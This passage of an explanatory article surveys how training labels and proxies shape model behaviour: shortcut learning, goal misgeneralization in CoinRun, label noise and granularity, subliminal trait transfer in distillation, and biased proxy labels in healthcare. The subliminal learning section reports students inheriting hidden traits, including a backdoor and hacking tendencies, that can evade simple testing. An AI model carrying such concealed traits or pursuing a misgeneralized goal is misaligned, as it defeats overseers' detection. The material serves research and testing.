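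Averaging several networks did not remove the bias, and neither did adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it. Shah and colleagues designed their datasets to separate simple from complex features cleanly, and they conjecture that their findings extend to natural data. They also proved the effect for a network with one hidden layer on a stylised dataset. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that this line of work lacked a general definition of a feature, and they supply one for one-hidden-layer networks.

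### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) independently vary a feature's predictivity, which is how often it matches the label, and its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. Each of their artificial examples contains two hidden numbers. The sign of the first, the core feature, matches the label 90% of the time. The sign of the second, the shortcut, matches the label no more often than that, but the researchers multiply the second number by a larger factor before mixing both into the input, to make it more available.

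Even an ideal classifier would make some use of both numbers, so Hermann and colleagues measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the ideal classifier did, on a scale from −1 to 1. When both features matched the label 90% of the time, networks relied more on the amplified one. They also relied too heavily on a shortcut that matched the label only 85% of the time if it was 64 times larger, and the excess grew with the number of layers. Purely linear models showed little bias. This result differs from that of the two-weight model above because both features there were perfect. When neither feature is perfect, the examples where a feature doesn't match the label keep affecting the weights, and a linear model has no spare capacity to memorise them.

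The same thing happened with pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, whose colours encoded the two hidden numbers. An image network relied too heavily on the circle's colour when the circle was larger than the square, even if that colour was the less reliable guide. This is one possible explanation for why networks use backgrounds, which usually cover more pixels than the object.

Recent theory connects availability to the kernel, the table of similarities between inputs. In a very wide network, the kernel determines which patterns of output training fits fastest. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) identifies shortcuts with these patterns and estimates availability from 500 Waterbirds training images. The estimate rose when the shortcut agreed with the true label more often, so on this measure availability is not fully independent of how well the shortcut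 predicts the label. When the paper tested two shortcuts at once, the measure missed the one that the network learned more slowly than the true label. Landbirds also far outnumbered waterbirds, and this imbalance acted as a further shortcut that nobody had planted.

### What retraining the last layer revealed

A network that ignores the bird in its answers may still encode it. Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a network on skewed data in the ordinary way, froze every layer except the last, and retrained the last layer on a smaller set with equal numbers of examples from each group. Because the frozen layers could not learn anything new about birds, any improvement had to come from giving more weight to features they already contained.

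The results were similar to those of group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues' method, which trains the whole network but counts the groups with the highest loss most heavily. With standard settings, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% on Waterbirds. That rose to 84.6% with a strong penalty on large weights and to 86.0% when training stopped after one pass through the data, since either measure keeps the network from fitting the training images perfectly. Under ordinary training, the strong penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%, because ordinary training minimises the average error, and a network that can no longer memorise the exceptions gets more of them wrong.

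So the skewed labels had mainly affected how the last layer weighted its inputs, and the intended feature was present but little used. This may depend on the network's starting weights, since the Waterbirds networks of Sagawa and colleagues had already been trained on other images and could already have encoded the shapes of birds. The frozen layers still encode the background. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to misleading correlations.

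### The 2026 reproducibility study

Delzer and Bender tested last-layer retraining and four other corrections under harsher conditions. For each of four image tasks, they assembled 1,000 images and made the misleading feature agree with the label in 98% of them, which left eight training images and two validation images in each of the two rare groups. In a second version of each task, they skewed only one of the two classes. In a fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, size already agreed with the label in 82% of the images because growing follicles are usually larger, but the correct criterion is the number of cell layers. All the networks started from random weights.

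The table gives accuracy in per cent for the versions with both classes skewed and for the follicles. The validation column uses images with the same skew as the training images. The other columns use test images, and all except the worst-group column average the four groups' accuracies.

| Task | Misleading feature | Validation | Test average | Worst group | Average after last-layer retraining | Average after CFKD |
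|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Background brightness | 97.5 | 51.1 | 1.8 | 52.1 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | Boldness of a watermark | 94.0 | 51.3 | 7.3 | 57.5 | 79.6 |
| Cancer in tissue | Hospital's colour cast | 99.0 | 55.3 | 9.2 | 63.2 | 78.7 |
| Blond hair | Gender | 92.0 | 72.7 | 38.2 | 73.1 | 79.1 |
| Follicle stage | Follicle size | 89.3 | 72.5 | 48.1 | 82.7 | 83.9 |

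A developer who checked only the validation images would have measured 99% accuracy for the cancer detector, but it was close to guessing once the hospital no longer indicated the diagnosis. The misleading correlation did less harm when the misleading feature was complex. The hair classifier relied on gender, which has no single visual marker, less than the smile classifier relied on the watermark, as simplicity bias would predict.

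Last-layer retraining did little except on the tissue and follicle images. This doesn't refute the original result, because Delzer and Bender had no spare images and retrained the layer on images the network had already seen. In most cases the network already classified all 32 of these images correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the weights barely changed. The method gained ten points on the follicle data, which provided 93 images per group.

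The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which came first on six of the nine datasets. It generates images that flip the network's answer and uses a teacher to check whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the image goes into the training set with its original label, which adds examples to the rare groups. This ranking calls for caution because Bender co-invented CFKD and because the teacher was a second network trained on data without the skew, which gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked. CFKD also failed on one version of the tissue task, where the average stayed at 75.4% and the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

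Choosing among the corrected networks was also difficult. With only two validation images per rare group, one lucky answer raises that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points, and the settings that scored best in validation often did not score best on the test images. The study tested only one architecture and only two-class tasks.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

The same ambiguity arises in reinforcement learning, where a reward takes the place of the label. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and runs past obstacles to a coin at the far right. The only reward is for collecting the coin, which is what the designers want. But in every level, an agent that aims for the right-hand end earns the same reward as one that aims for the coin.

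Di Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still ran and jumped competently, but generally ignored the coin and went to the end. The researchers counted these cases separately from those where an agent died or got stuck, since those failures would only show a lack of skill. In this sense, the agents had learned to pursue a different goal from the one the reward specified.

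This would be hard to see from the success rate alone. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent ran past coins that were not in its path. The paper suggests that it could have scored higher than the baseline because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

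More varied training levels corrected the behaviour. Di Langosco and colleagues found that agents ignored the coin less often as the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin increased. In a separate replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected coins placed anywhere. This fix is much easier than any found for Waterbirds, probably because almost all of the replication's training levels separated the coin from the end wall, whereas only one bird in twenty appeared on the unusual background.

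### What the experimenter has to know

All of these tests require experimenters to know the shortcut in advance. They must identify the background as the shortcut before they can compute accuracy by background, swap backgrounds in edited images or balance them in a retraining set. Knowing the shortcut also lets experimenters test audit tools on planted correlations, such as artifacts added to skin images, but a developer with an ordinary dataset doesn't know which shortcuts it contains.

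Group DRO can improve accuracy on the worst group even when the misleading attribute is only guessed approximately. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the hair-colour experiment with lipstick in place of gender and added four irrelevant attributes, which gave 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they used gender itself and 37.8% under ordinary training.

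The design cannot detect a shortcut that nobody has guessed at, and even carefully constructed datasets contain shortcuts that nobody intended. Delzer and Bender used a tool that groups images by which parts influenced the network's answer, hoping to recover the features they had planted. In one version of the tissue images, the tool instead picked out a black bar that happened to appear only on healthy samples. In the hair-colour images, it often grouped people by background colour. Delzer and Bender had no labels for the bar or the background, so they could not measure how much the networks' accuracy depended on either.

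## Experiments that change the labels and keep the inputs

If two networks have the same architecture and training inputs, and only their labels differ, any consistent difference between them comes from the labels. Researchers have used this design with random labels, broader or narrower classes, labels that preserve disagreement between people, and labels that another model wrote.

### Random labels

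In 2017, Zhang and colleagues replaced the correct class of every training image with a random one and found that standard image networks could still fit all the labels. No rule connects these labels to the images, so the networks must have memorised them. A perfect training score is therefore no evidence that the labels made sense.

A very wide network could fit random labels without changing its internal features, because random features can support almost any set of answers. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on random labels leaves the features random. Their measure, the information imbalance, takes each image's nearest neighbour in the activations of network A and finds that neighbour's rank by distance from the same image in network B. For N images, the imbalance from A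 to B is the average rank multiplied by 2/N. It is close to 0 if neighbours in A are also neighbours in B, and close to 1 if closeness in A does not predict closeness in B. If A predicts B better than B predicts A, then A is more informative.

The test used handwritten digits and networks with one hidden layer. Features learned from correct labels and random features were equally informative. Features learned from random labels became less informative than random features once the networks had at least 20 weights per training image and the training set was large. The researchers also froze each set of features and trained a classifier on top to recognize the digits. Random features gave higher accuracy than features learned from random labels, because training had changed the learned features to encode meaningless labels. The gap narrowed in the largest networks.

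### Partly wrong labels

Umar and colleagues also replaced only some of the labels with random ones, for both the digits and CIFAR-10. In small networks, the noise made the features slightly more informative, probably by discouraging overfitting. In larger networks, the correct labels gave better features, but in very large ones the difference almost disappeared. The outputs of these very large networks still varied with the noise, so most of the damage was in the last step, where the network turns features into answers. Last-layer retraining on Waterbirds had produced a similar result. Umar and colleagues tested only random label errors, not errors that follow a pattern.

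A follow-up compares pairs of networks that train separately on noisy data. For a linear network with two layers, Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, derive how strongly the directions that the two networks learn correlate:

ρ = S / (S + 1/(a − 1)), for a > 1

Here S is the ratio of signal to noise in the labels and a is the number of training examples per input dimension. If signal and noise are equally strong, the correlation is 0.8 with five examples per dimension, 0.5 with two and only 0.09 with 1.1. Below one example per dimension a different formula applies, and the correlation rises slightly, to 0.17 at a = 0.5. The correlation is lowest when the network has just enough capacity to fit its training data. Nonlinear networks trained on real images followed the same pattern, and more label noise made the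 networks less similar. More accurate networks were not always more similar to each other.

### Eight classes instead of a thousand

Labels can also be correct but less detailed. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, varied the number of classes in ImageNet, a collection of about 1.26 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They derived the broad classes from existing networks, including CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions:

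1. They ran every photograph through CLIP, which turned it into a list of 768 numbers, and scaled all the lists to the same length.
2. They computed the principal components of these lists, which are the directions along which the photographs differ most.
3. They split the photographs at the median of the first component, which gave two classes. In CLIP, this component separates natural objects from manufactured ones.
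4. They split all the photographs again at the median of the second component, which gave four classes, and continued up to six components and 64 classes.

With three splits, b₁, b₂ and b₃ are each 1 if a photograph lies above the median on the corresponding component and 0 otherwise. The photograph's class is 4b₁ + 2b₂ + b₃, a number from 0 to 7. This label carries at most 3 bits of information, compared with about 10 bits for a label with 1,000 possible categories.

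Mehta and Bonner then trained networks from random starting weights to predict these classes. The main architecture resembled AlexNet, an image network from 2012. Only the size of the output layer changed with the number of classes. They used a network trained on the original 1,000 categories as the baseline.

They compared the trained networks with three sources of data:

- brain scans (fMRI) of eight people, who each saw about 10,000 natural scenes
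- electrode recordings from two macaques, which saw more than 22,000 pictures of objects
- about 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people, who picked the odd one out of three pictures

The units of a network don't correspond to locations in a brain, so Mehta and Bonner compared patterns of similarity. For every pair of images, they calculated one minus the correlation between the network's two sets of activations, and did the same for the two brain responses. The alignment score is the rank correlation between the two resulting lists. A network scores well if the brain responds similarly to the same pairs of images that the network represents as similar. They chose each network's best layer using one set of images and calculated the score on another.

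Networks trained on as few as eight classes aligned with high-level visual cortex at least as well as the 1,000-class network did, in both humans and macaques. They matched human similarity judgements clearly better, and the eight-class network agreed with people more closely for 82% of the 1,854 kinds of object. It also scored higher than much larger pretrained models, including CLIP itself, though Mehta and Bonner did not test whether those differences were statistically significant. Networks trained with coarse labels on only 10,000 images still agreed with people better than the 1,000-class network trained on the full set. The general result held for three newer architectures, each trained once per condition.

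A control experiment applied the same median splits to the raw pixels, which produced classes based on properties such as brightness and contrast. Networks trained on these classes were less aligned with high-level cortex than an untrained network, so having few classes is not enough, and it also matters where the boundaries between them fall. With classes from WordNet, a dictionary-like hierarchy of nouns, the networks needed 57 classes to exceed the baseline on human cortex and 10 to exceed it on similarity judgements. Eight handmade classes worked better, matching the baseline on cortex and exceeding it on the judgements. These classes combined three distinctions: natural or manufactured, small enough to hold or larger, and indoor or outdoor.

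### What the alignment score measures

The alignment score gives every unit in a layer equal weight, so it depends on both what the layer encodes and which distinctions dominate it. Mehta and Bonner also fitted encoding models, which choose the weights that best predict the response at each point in the brain. By this measure, the coarse networks came close to the 1,000-class network at eight classes and matched it by 32. The 1,000-class network therefore seems to encode the relevant information too, but broad groups such as animals, food and vehicles stand out less in it. Discarding detail from the 1,000-class network did not reproduce the coarse networks' alignment, so coarse training reorganises the features.

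Training made little difference to alignment in the early visual areas, and the untrained network scored highest in the macaques' primary visual cortex. The architecture alone can therefore account for some alignment, without any labels.

"Three bits per image" also understates how much information the labels contain. CLIP learned from a huge number of captioned images, and that knowledge determined the class boundaries. The handmade classes show that CLIP isn't necessary, but making them still takes someone who already knows which distinctions matter to people.

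The score does not measure whether a network can do a particular task, or which features its answers depend on. A network may group dogs with other animals much as people do and still be unable to tell two breeds apart. Mehta and Bonner accept that recognising specific objects requires learning more than a handful of broad classes.

### Why finer labels can transfer better

In studies that measure accuracy on a later task, networks trained on finer labels have tended to do better. *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) trained networks on narrow classes such as "dog" and "cat", then converted their predictions to broad ones such as "carnivore". On CIFAR-10 and two subsets of ImageNet, fine labels on 40% of the training data gave higher accuracy on the broad classes than coarse labels on all of it.

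*Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023) studied transfer, in which a network trains on one dataset and then continues training on another. The researchers pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, using either its most specific labels or broader ones. The most specific labels led to the best results on the 1,000-class version. A later paper, *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024), explains that they made the broader labels by moving each image's label a fixed number of steps up the WordNet hierarchy.

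In their theoretical explanation, coarse labels teach a network only the common, easy features, while fine labels also make it learn rarer ones. Suppose most sick cows droop their heads, whatever their illness. A network trained only to separate sick cows from healthy ones can classify most photographs correctly from the head alone. If the labels name the illness, the network also has to use features such as swollen joints and damaged hooves. It can then recognise a lame cow that holds its head up, which the first network would misclassify. The proof assumes data with a suitable hierarchy. In experiments on photographs of plants and animals, the benefit also required a meaningful hierarchy of labels and a good match between the pretraining labels and the later task.

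These results are compatible with Mehta and Bonner's. Broad labels can make the main groups stand out as they do for people, while narrow labels add features that help with difficult cases. The best labels for matching human perception may therefore differ from the best labels for accuracy on unusual examples.

### Soft labels and human disagreement

Most datasets reduce several people's judgements to one label. If six of ten people call a blurred animal a cat and four call it a dog, the majority label is "cat", and the log loss on that image is lowest when the network gives "cat" a probability of 1. A soft label keeps the 60/40 split, so the loss is lowest when that probability is 0.6. Label smoothing, a common training technique that Mehta and Bonner also used, spreads a small share of the probability evenly over all classes. This discourages overconfidence but carries no information about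 which images are ambiguous.

In 2019, Peterson and colleagues tested soft labels based on human judgements. They collected about 50 judgements for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 and trained networks on the share of judgements each category received. These networks did better on images from other sources than networks trained on single labels, and small adversarial changes to an image misled them less often.

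Disagreement can have several causes, though, and soft labels combine them all. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* separates them with a model from psychological testing. The tendency of person i to label item j correctly on occasion t is

μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ is the true answer, βⱼ is the item's difficulty, ρᵢ is the person's lasting habits or expertise, and σᵢⱼₜ is passing influences such as tiredness. For subjective questions, such as whether a remark is offensive, the framework adds a term δᵢⱼ for the person's stable reading of the item. If δᵢⱼ is large, there may be no single correct label to recover.

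The researchers applied this to 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators judged whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their answers. Two months later, the same annotators reviewed all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. When the researchers counted any departure from the consensus as an error, the odds of an error were about nine times higher for ambiguous pairs. Part of that link comes from the method, because the researchers also used the annotations to measure ambiguity. When they instead counted a label as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, nearly all the systematic variation was between annotators rather than between pairs.

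The paper concludes that this task is better described by several individual truths than by one shared truth, and suggests training on distributions of labels. Its third analysis supports this conclusion less clearly. Whether a reviewer accepted a label depended about equally on the reviewer (variance 1.16) and on the item (0.94), while the pairing of annotator and reviewer added only 0.23. Under the paper's criterion for individual truths, the pairings should have mattered much more than the items. Four annotators are also too few for firm estimates of how people differ.

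Annotators may agree consistently because they share a habit, such as assuming that sentences with many words in common follow from each other. A soft label would preserve that habit, and a network could learn it along with any real ambiguity. The paper analysed the annotations but trained no network on them, so it doesn't show how much this would matter in practice.

### Labels written by another model

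Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that in distillation, a student can pick up a trait from the teacher's responses even when no reader would notice the trait in them. They called this subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they gave the teacher an instruction saying that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every response that contained anything except numbers in the right format and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student started from the same model as the teacher but without the instruction. After fine-tuning, it named owls as its favourite animal much more often. As a control, they trained another student on numbers that the same model generated without the instruction.

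One explanation involves steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) calculated a steering vector by averaging the change in activations that an instruction such as "You love cats" produces in the teacher. This vector also slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student can match those numbers by learning a similar vector, which then affects its answers about animals too.

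Their interventions support this account. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students picked up almost none of the preference. When they replaced the corresponding part of a trained student's activations with that of the original model, more than half of the preference disappeared. The account also predicts which traits fail to transfer. Adding the vector for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs did not change the original model's stated preference, and students did not pick up those preferences.

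### How the training method affects the transfer

Transfer depends heavily on how the student trains. Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights W₀ fixed and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

The matrices B and A are narrow, and their shared dimension r, the rank, limits how many independent changes they can make. The factor α scales the correction. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of rank 1 has 8,192 adjustable numbers, compared with almost 17 million under full fine-tuning.

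Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at medium ranks and vanished under full fine-tuning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the finding about medium ranks. Low ranks need higher learning rates, and when Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. With 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, the student with a rank-1 correction named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while the fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time.

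Other ways of restricting the student had a similar effect. High-rank students acquired the preference when large weight changes were penalised or when they trained on more distinct examples. Repeating a small set of examples helped less. Full fine-tuning could also transfer the preference, but it needed orders of magnitude more data than a rank-2 correction. Feng and colleagues hypothesize that these restrictions favour simpler solutions, and that a general preference for cats is a simpler way to match the numbers than many separate adjustments. These results mean that developers cannot assume that keeping the student close to its original weights will prevent the transfer.

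Blank and colleagues also reported that transfer requires an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later contradicted this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They observed transfer with ordinary gradient descent and full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, an open research model with 160 million weights, though gradient descent needed a much higher learning rate than an adaptive optimiser.

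The effect also depends on the wording around the numbers. Nief and colleagues trained students of teachers that favored wolves, using the default system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation) of Qwen, an open language model. At rank 32, the students mentioned wolves in 50.4% of their answers under the same prompt and 12.9% under an empty one. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. Switching off the learned correction at the word "Qwen" in the prompt removed most of the effect.

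### Different teachers and students

In Cloud and colleagues' theory, a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher moves towards the teacher, under certain conditions, when it trains on the teacher's outputs. They found no transfer between models with different starting weights, which suggested that shared starting weights might be necessary. Tang and colleagues tested this with models that differed in known ways. They counted a student as a success if it was more likely to name the target animal than every control student was.

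| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise among successes, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

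Runs succeeded more often than chance would explain in every row, so transfer does not require shared starting weights, although they make it much stronger. The last column overstates the typical effect because it leaves out unsuccessful runs. Feng and colleagues also found only weak transfer of this kind between different base models.

Part of the signal in the numbers is how often each number comes first in a list. Tang and colleagues measured these frequencies in the biased teacher's lists, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. In Pythia models, the new lists kept 40–92% of the transfer, although their numbers had no relation to the prompt or to each other. In OLMo models, they kept 5–36%. Similar earlier experiments on instruction-tuned models found that almost none of the transfer remained, so the signal probably takes different forms in different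 models.

In another experiment by Tang and colleagues, the student wrote ordinary text and learned from soft labels, the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The preference transferred more consistently and after less training than with numbers. A few hundred distinct texts, used repeatedly, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000. The link to the trait is less hidden here, because the labels include a probability for "bear" even where the text doesn't mention bears. In a version where the loss used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, excluding animal names sharply reduced transfer but did not eliminate it.

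### What can transfer, and how testers can miss it

Traits other than favourite animals can also transfer. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students acquired better letter counting, a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) and a tendency to hack in a simulated task. The results depended on the precise set-up, so they show that such transfer is possible but not that it is common. The student's new trait may also differ from the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), training on a teacher with one preference often also raised the probability of related preferences.

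In the number experiments, reading the training data would not reveal the trait, and giving the student a short questionnaire might not either. Feng and colleagues found that many students replied "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers. They recommend testing with both direct questions and unrelated requests, such as asking for a short story. Findings by Nief and colleagues suggest repeating these tests with the system prompt used in the student's training.

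## Studies of prediction systems trained on a proxy

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. Places are expensive, so they use commercial risk scores to help choose who gets them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used scores. Unlike most outside researchers, they had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and label, and medical records showing how ill the patients became.

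### The health-cost algorithm

The records came from a large academic hospital and covered 2013 to 2015. They included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all insured. The algorithm used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

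Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than White patients, who had 3.8. The two groups would be equally ill on average if the score measured health needs equally well in both.

The algorithm predicted its label, cost, accurately for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. At the median score, the figures were $5,147 and $4,995. The gap in health arose because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The difference was still $1,144 when the researchers held the specific illnesses constant. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Barriers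 to access and differences in how doctors treat patients could contribute to this pattern.

The researchers estimated how the gap affected selection by simulating a list without it. They took a White patient just above the threshold and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients among those automatically identified for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses recorded during the year being predicted, so a real model could not match it exactly. It also left out doctors' role in enrolment decisions.

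### Training on other labels

In a more realistic test, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. They excluded race from the inputs and used the same training procedure each time, so only the label differed. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
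|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but all three also did reasonably well on the other outcomes. The share of Black patients in the high-risk group nearly doubled between the first model and the last, however, so a developer comparing only these columns might have wrongly considered the labels interchangeable.

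Doctors' judgement did little to offset the effect of the original label. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled the same share of patients from each band of scores but chosen them at random, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have made it 26.9%.

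The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, the Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This was a first step towards a future version of the product, and the article does not report whether the new label went into use.

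The article doesn't name the type of model behind the score, so the case is not evidence about neural networks in particular. The lesson about labels still applies to them, because the output with the lowest loss depends on the labels and the loss function, whatever the type of model. A model that predicted spending more accurately would have reproduced the racial gap in spending more closely.

### Is recorded illness any better?

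Obermeyer and colleagues arguably replaced one proxy with another. A chronic condition enters the records only if the patient sees a doctor and the doctor diagnoses it. If Black patients have more trouble getting care than White patients, their records probably miss more illnesses.

Missed diagnoses of this kind would make the true health gap larger than the recorded one, so they can't account for the recorded gap. The researchers also checked measurements that don't depend on a doctor's diagnosis. At equal scores, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Black patients also had more severe kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

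Laboratory values are also incomplete, because clinics can test only the patients who come in. If a clinic tested Black patients only when they were visibly ill, those with results would be sicker on average than Black patients as a whole. In their 2021 playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that none of these measures is free of bias and recommend using several. They also describe the laboratory finding slightly more cautiously than in the original article, saying that it holds for most laboratory values and most levels of risk. The finding is persuasive mainly because diagnoses and blood tests support the same conclusion despite having different weaknesses.

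In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) raise another objection, that the programme itself may change costs. They treated cost and medical need as yes-or-no outcomes and counted how often the two disagreed. Among patients without the medical need, 37% counted as high-cost overall, compared with 64% in the programme. Among patients with the need, the cost measure missed 38% overall and 13% in the programme. Closer supervision could explain these differences, because it generates bills, but so could selection, because the hospital chose patients partly on their predicted costs.

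The objection probably doesn't change the main result. Only 1.3% of the observations came from enrolled patients, and Obermeyer and colleagues ran checks that ruled out a large effect of the programme on the health measures. The objection matters more for someone training a new model to decide who should enrol, because they need to know how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Guerdan and colleagues propose estimating separate label-error rates for enrolled and unenrolled patients, then reweighting the records to correct for who was enrolled. Their method assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the enrolment decision and the outcome, which is often doubtful in a hospital.

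### When treatment changes the label

In the mid-1990s, a neural network trained on records from hospitals in the Pittsburgh area learned that asthma was associated with a low risk of dying from pneumonia. The association was real, because hospitals treated asthmatics with pneumonia so aggressively that they died at a lower rate than the general population. The philosopher Eran Tal recounts the case in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*.

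A hypothetical example shows why the model would have been dangerous. Suppose that under ordinary care pneumonia kills 10% of patients without asthma and would kill 20% of those with asthma, but intensive treatment reduces the asthmatics' risk to 5%. A model trained on the hospital's records would correctly predict 5% for asthmatics and 10% for everyone else. If doctors gave beds to the patients with the highest predicted risk, asthmatics would lose the intensive treatment and their risk would rise towards 20%.

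The label accurately recorded who died, but the doctors needed to know the risk of death if every patient received the same treatment. More records would only have made the 5% estimate more precise. Someone noticed the problem during development, before the network could affect patients. Examining a model can expose such a strange association, but Tal points out that a fully transparent model would have learned it too.

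Models that warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, could rely on clinicians' actions in another way. A hypothetical model might take orders for blood cultures and antibiotics as inputs. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders both, so the model could score well in testing by detecting the doctor's suspicion, and its warning would come too late to be useful. If the label is a recorded diagnosis, patients whose sepsis nobody recognised would also be labelled healthy. Testers could expose the first problem by scoring only the predictions made before the first such order, but finding the missed cases would require a separate review of patients' records.

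The playbook gives a real example of the missed-case problem. A health organisation wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to diabetics with high blood sugar. The common approach is to train a model on all patients to predict who will have a high HbA1c result, which treats untested patients as if their results were low. The organisation instead trained its model only on tested patients and applied it to everyone. It planned to send home-testing kits to the untested patients with the highest predictions. In early results, these patients were disproportionately from racial minorities and poorer neighbourhoods. The kits also help check the model, because a pattern learned from tested patients may not hold for people who never see a doctor.

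### Labels taken from past decisions

Employers and universities often want to predict who will succeed, but they observe success only for people they accepted. Past decisions are available for every applicant, so developers use them as the label. A model trained on these labels learns to imitate the past decisions, including any prejudice in them.

Coston (2026) gives two examples in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*. An algorithm trained on earlier admissions decisions influenced real admissions at St George's Medical School, which withdrew it because it screened out women and racial minorities. A recruiting algorithm at Amazon penalised applications that mentioned women's colleges, though Coston does not say whether recruiters relied on it.

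Coston's third example is a deployed system for detecting welfare fraud in Britain. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish, so the Department for Work and Pensions used any inaccuracy in a claim as the proxy. This label puts someone who misread a form in the same class as someone who lied on it. Investigators later found that the system's error rates differed by age and disability. That finding alone doesn't show that the proxy caused the differences, since poor data on some groups could produce them even with a correct label.

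### How to audit the target

The playbook, published by the Center for Applied AI at Chicago Booth, turns the lessons of the health-cost study into a procedure for organisations. It defines an algorithm broadly enough to include simple scoring rules, and sets out four steps:

1. **Inventory.** The organisation lists every algorithm it uses or is developing, and puts a senior person in charge of the list.
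2. **Screen.** For each algorithm, staff write down the target construct and the label, judge how likely a mismatch is to harm particular groups, and test the riskiest algorithms first.
3. **Retrain.** Developers try a label closer to the target construct. If they have no such label, they look for better data, and if that fails the organisation suspends or abandons the algorithm.
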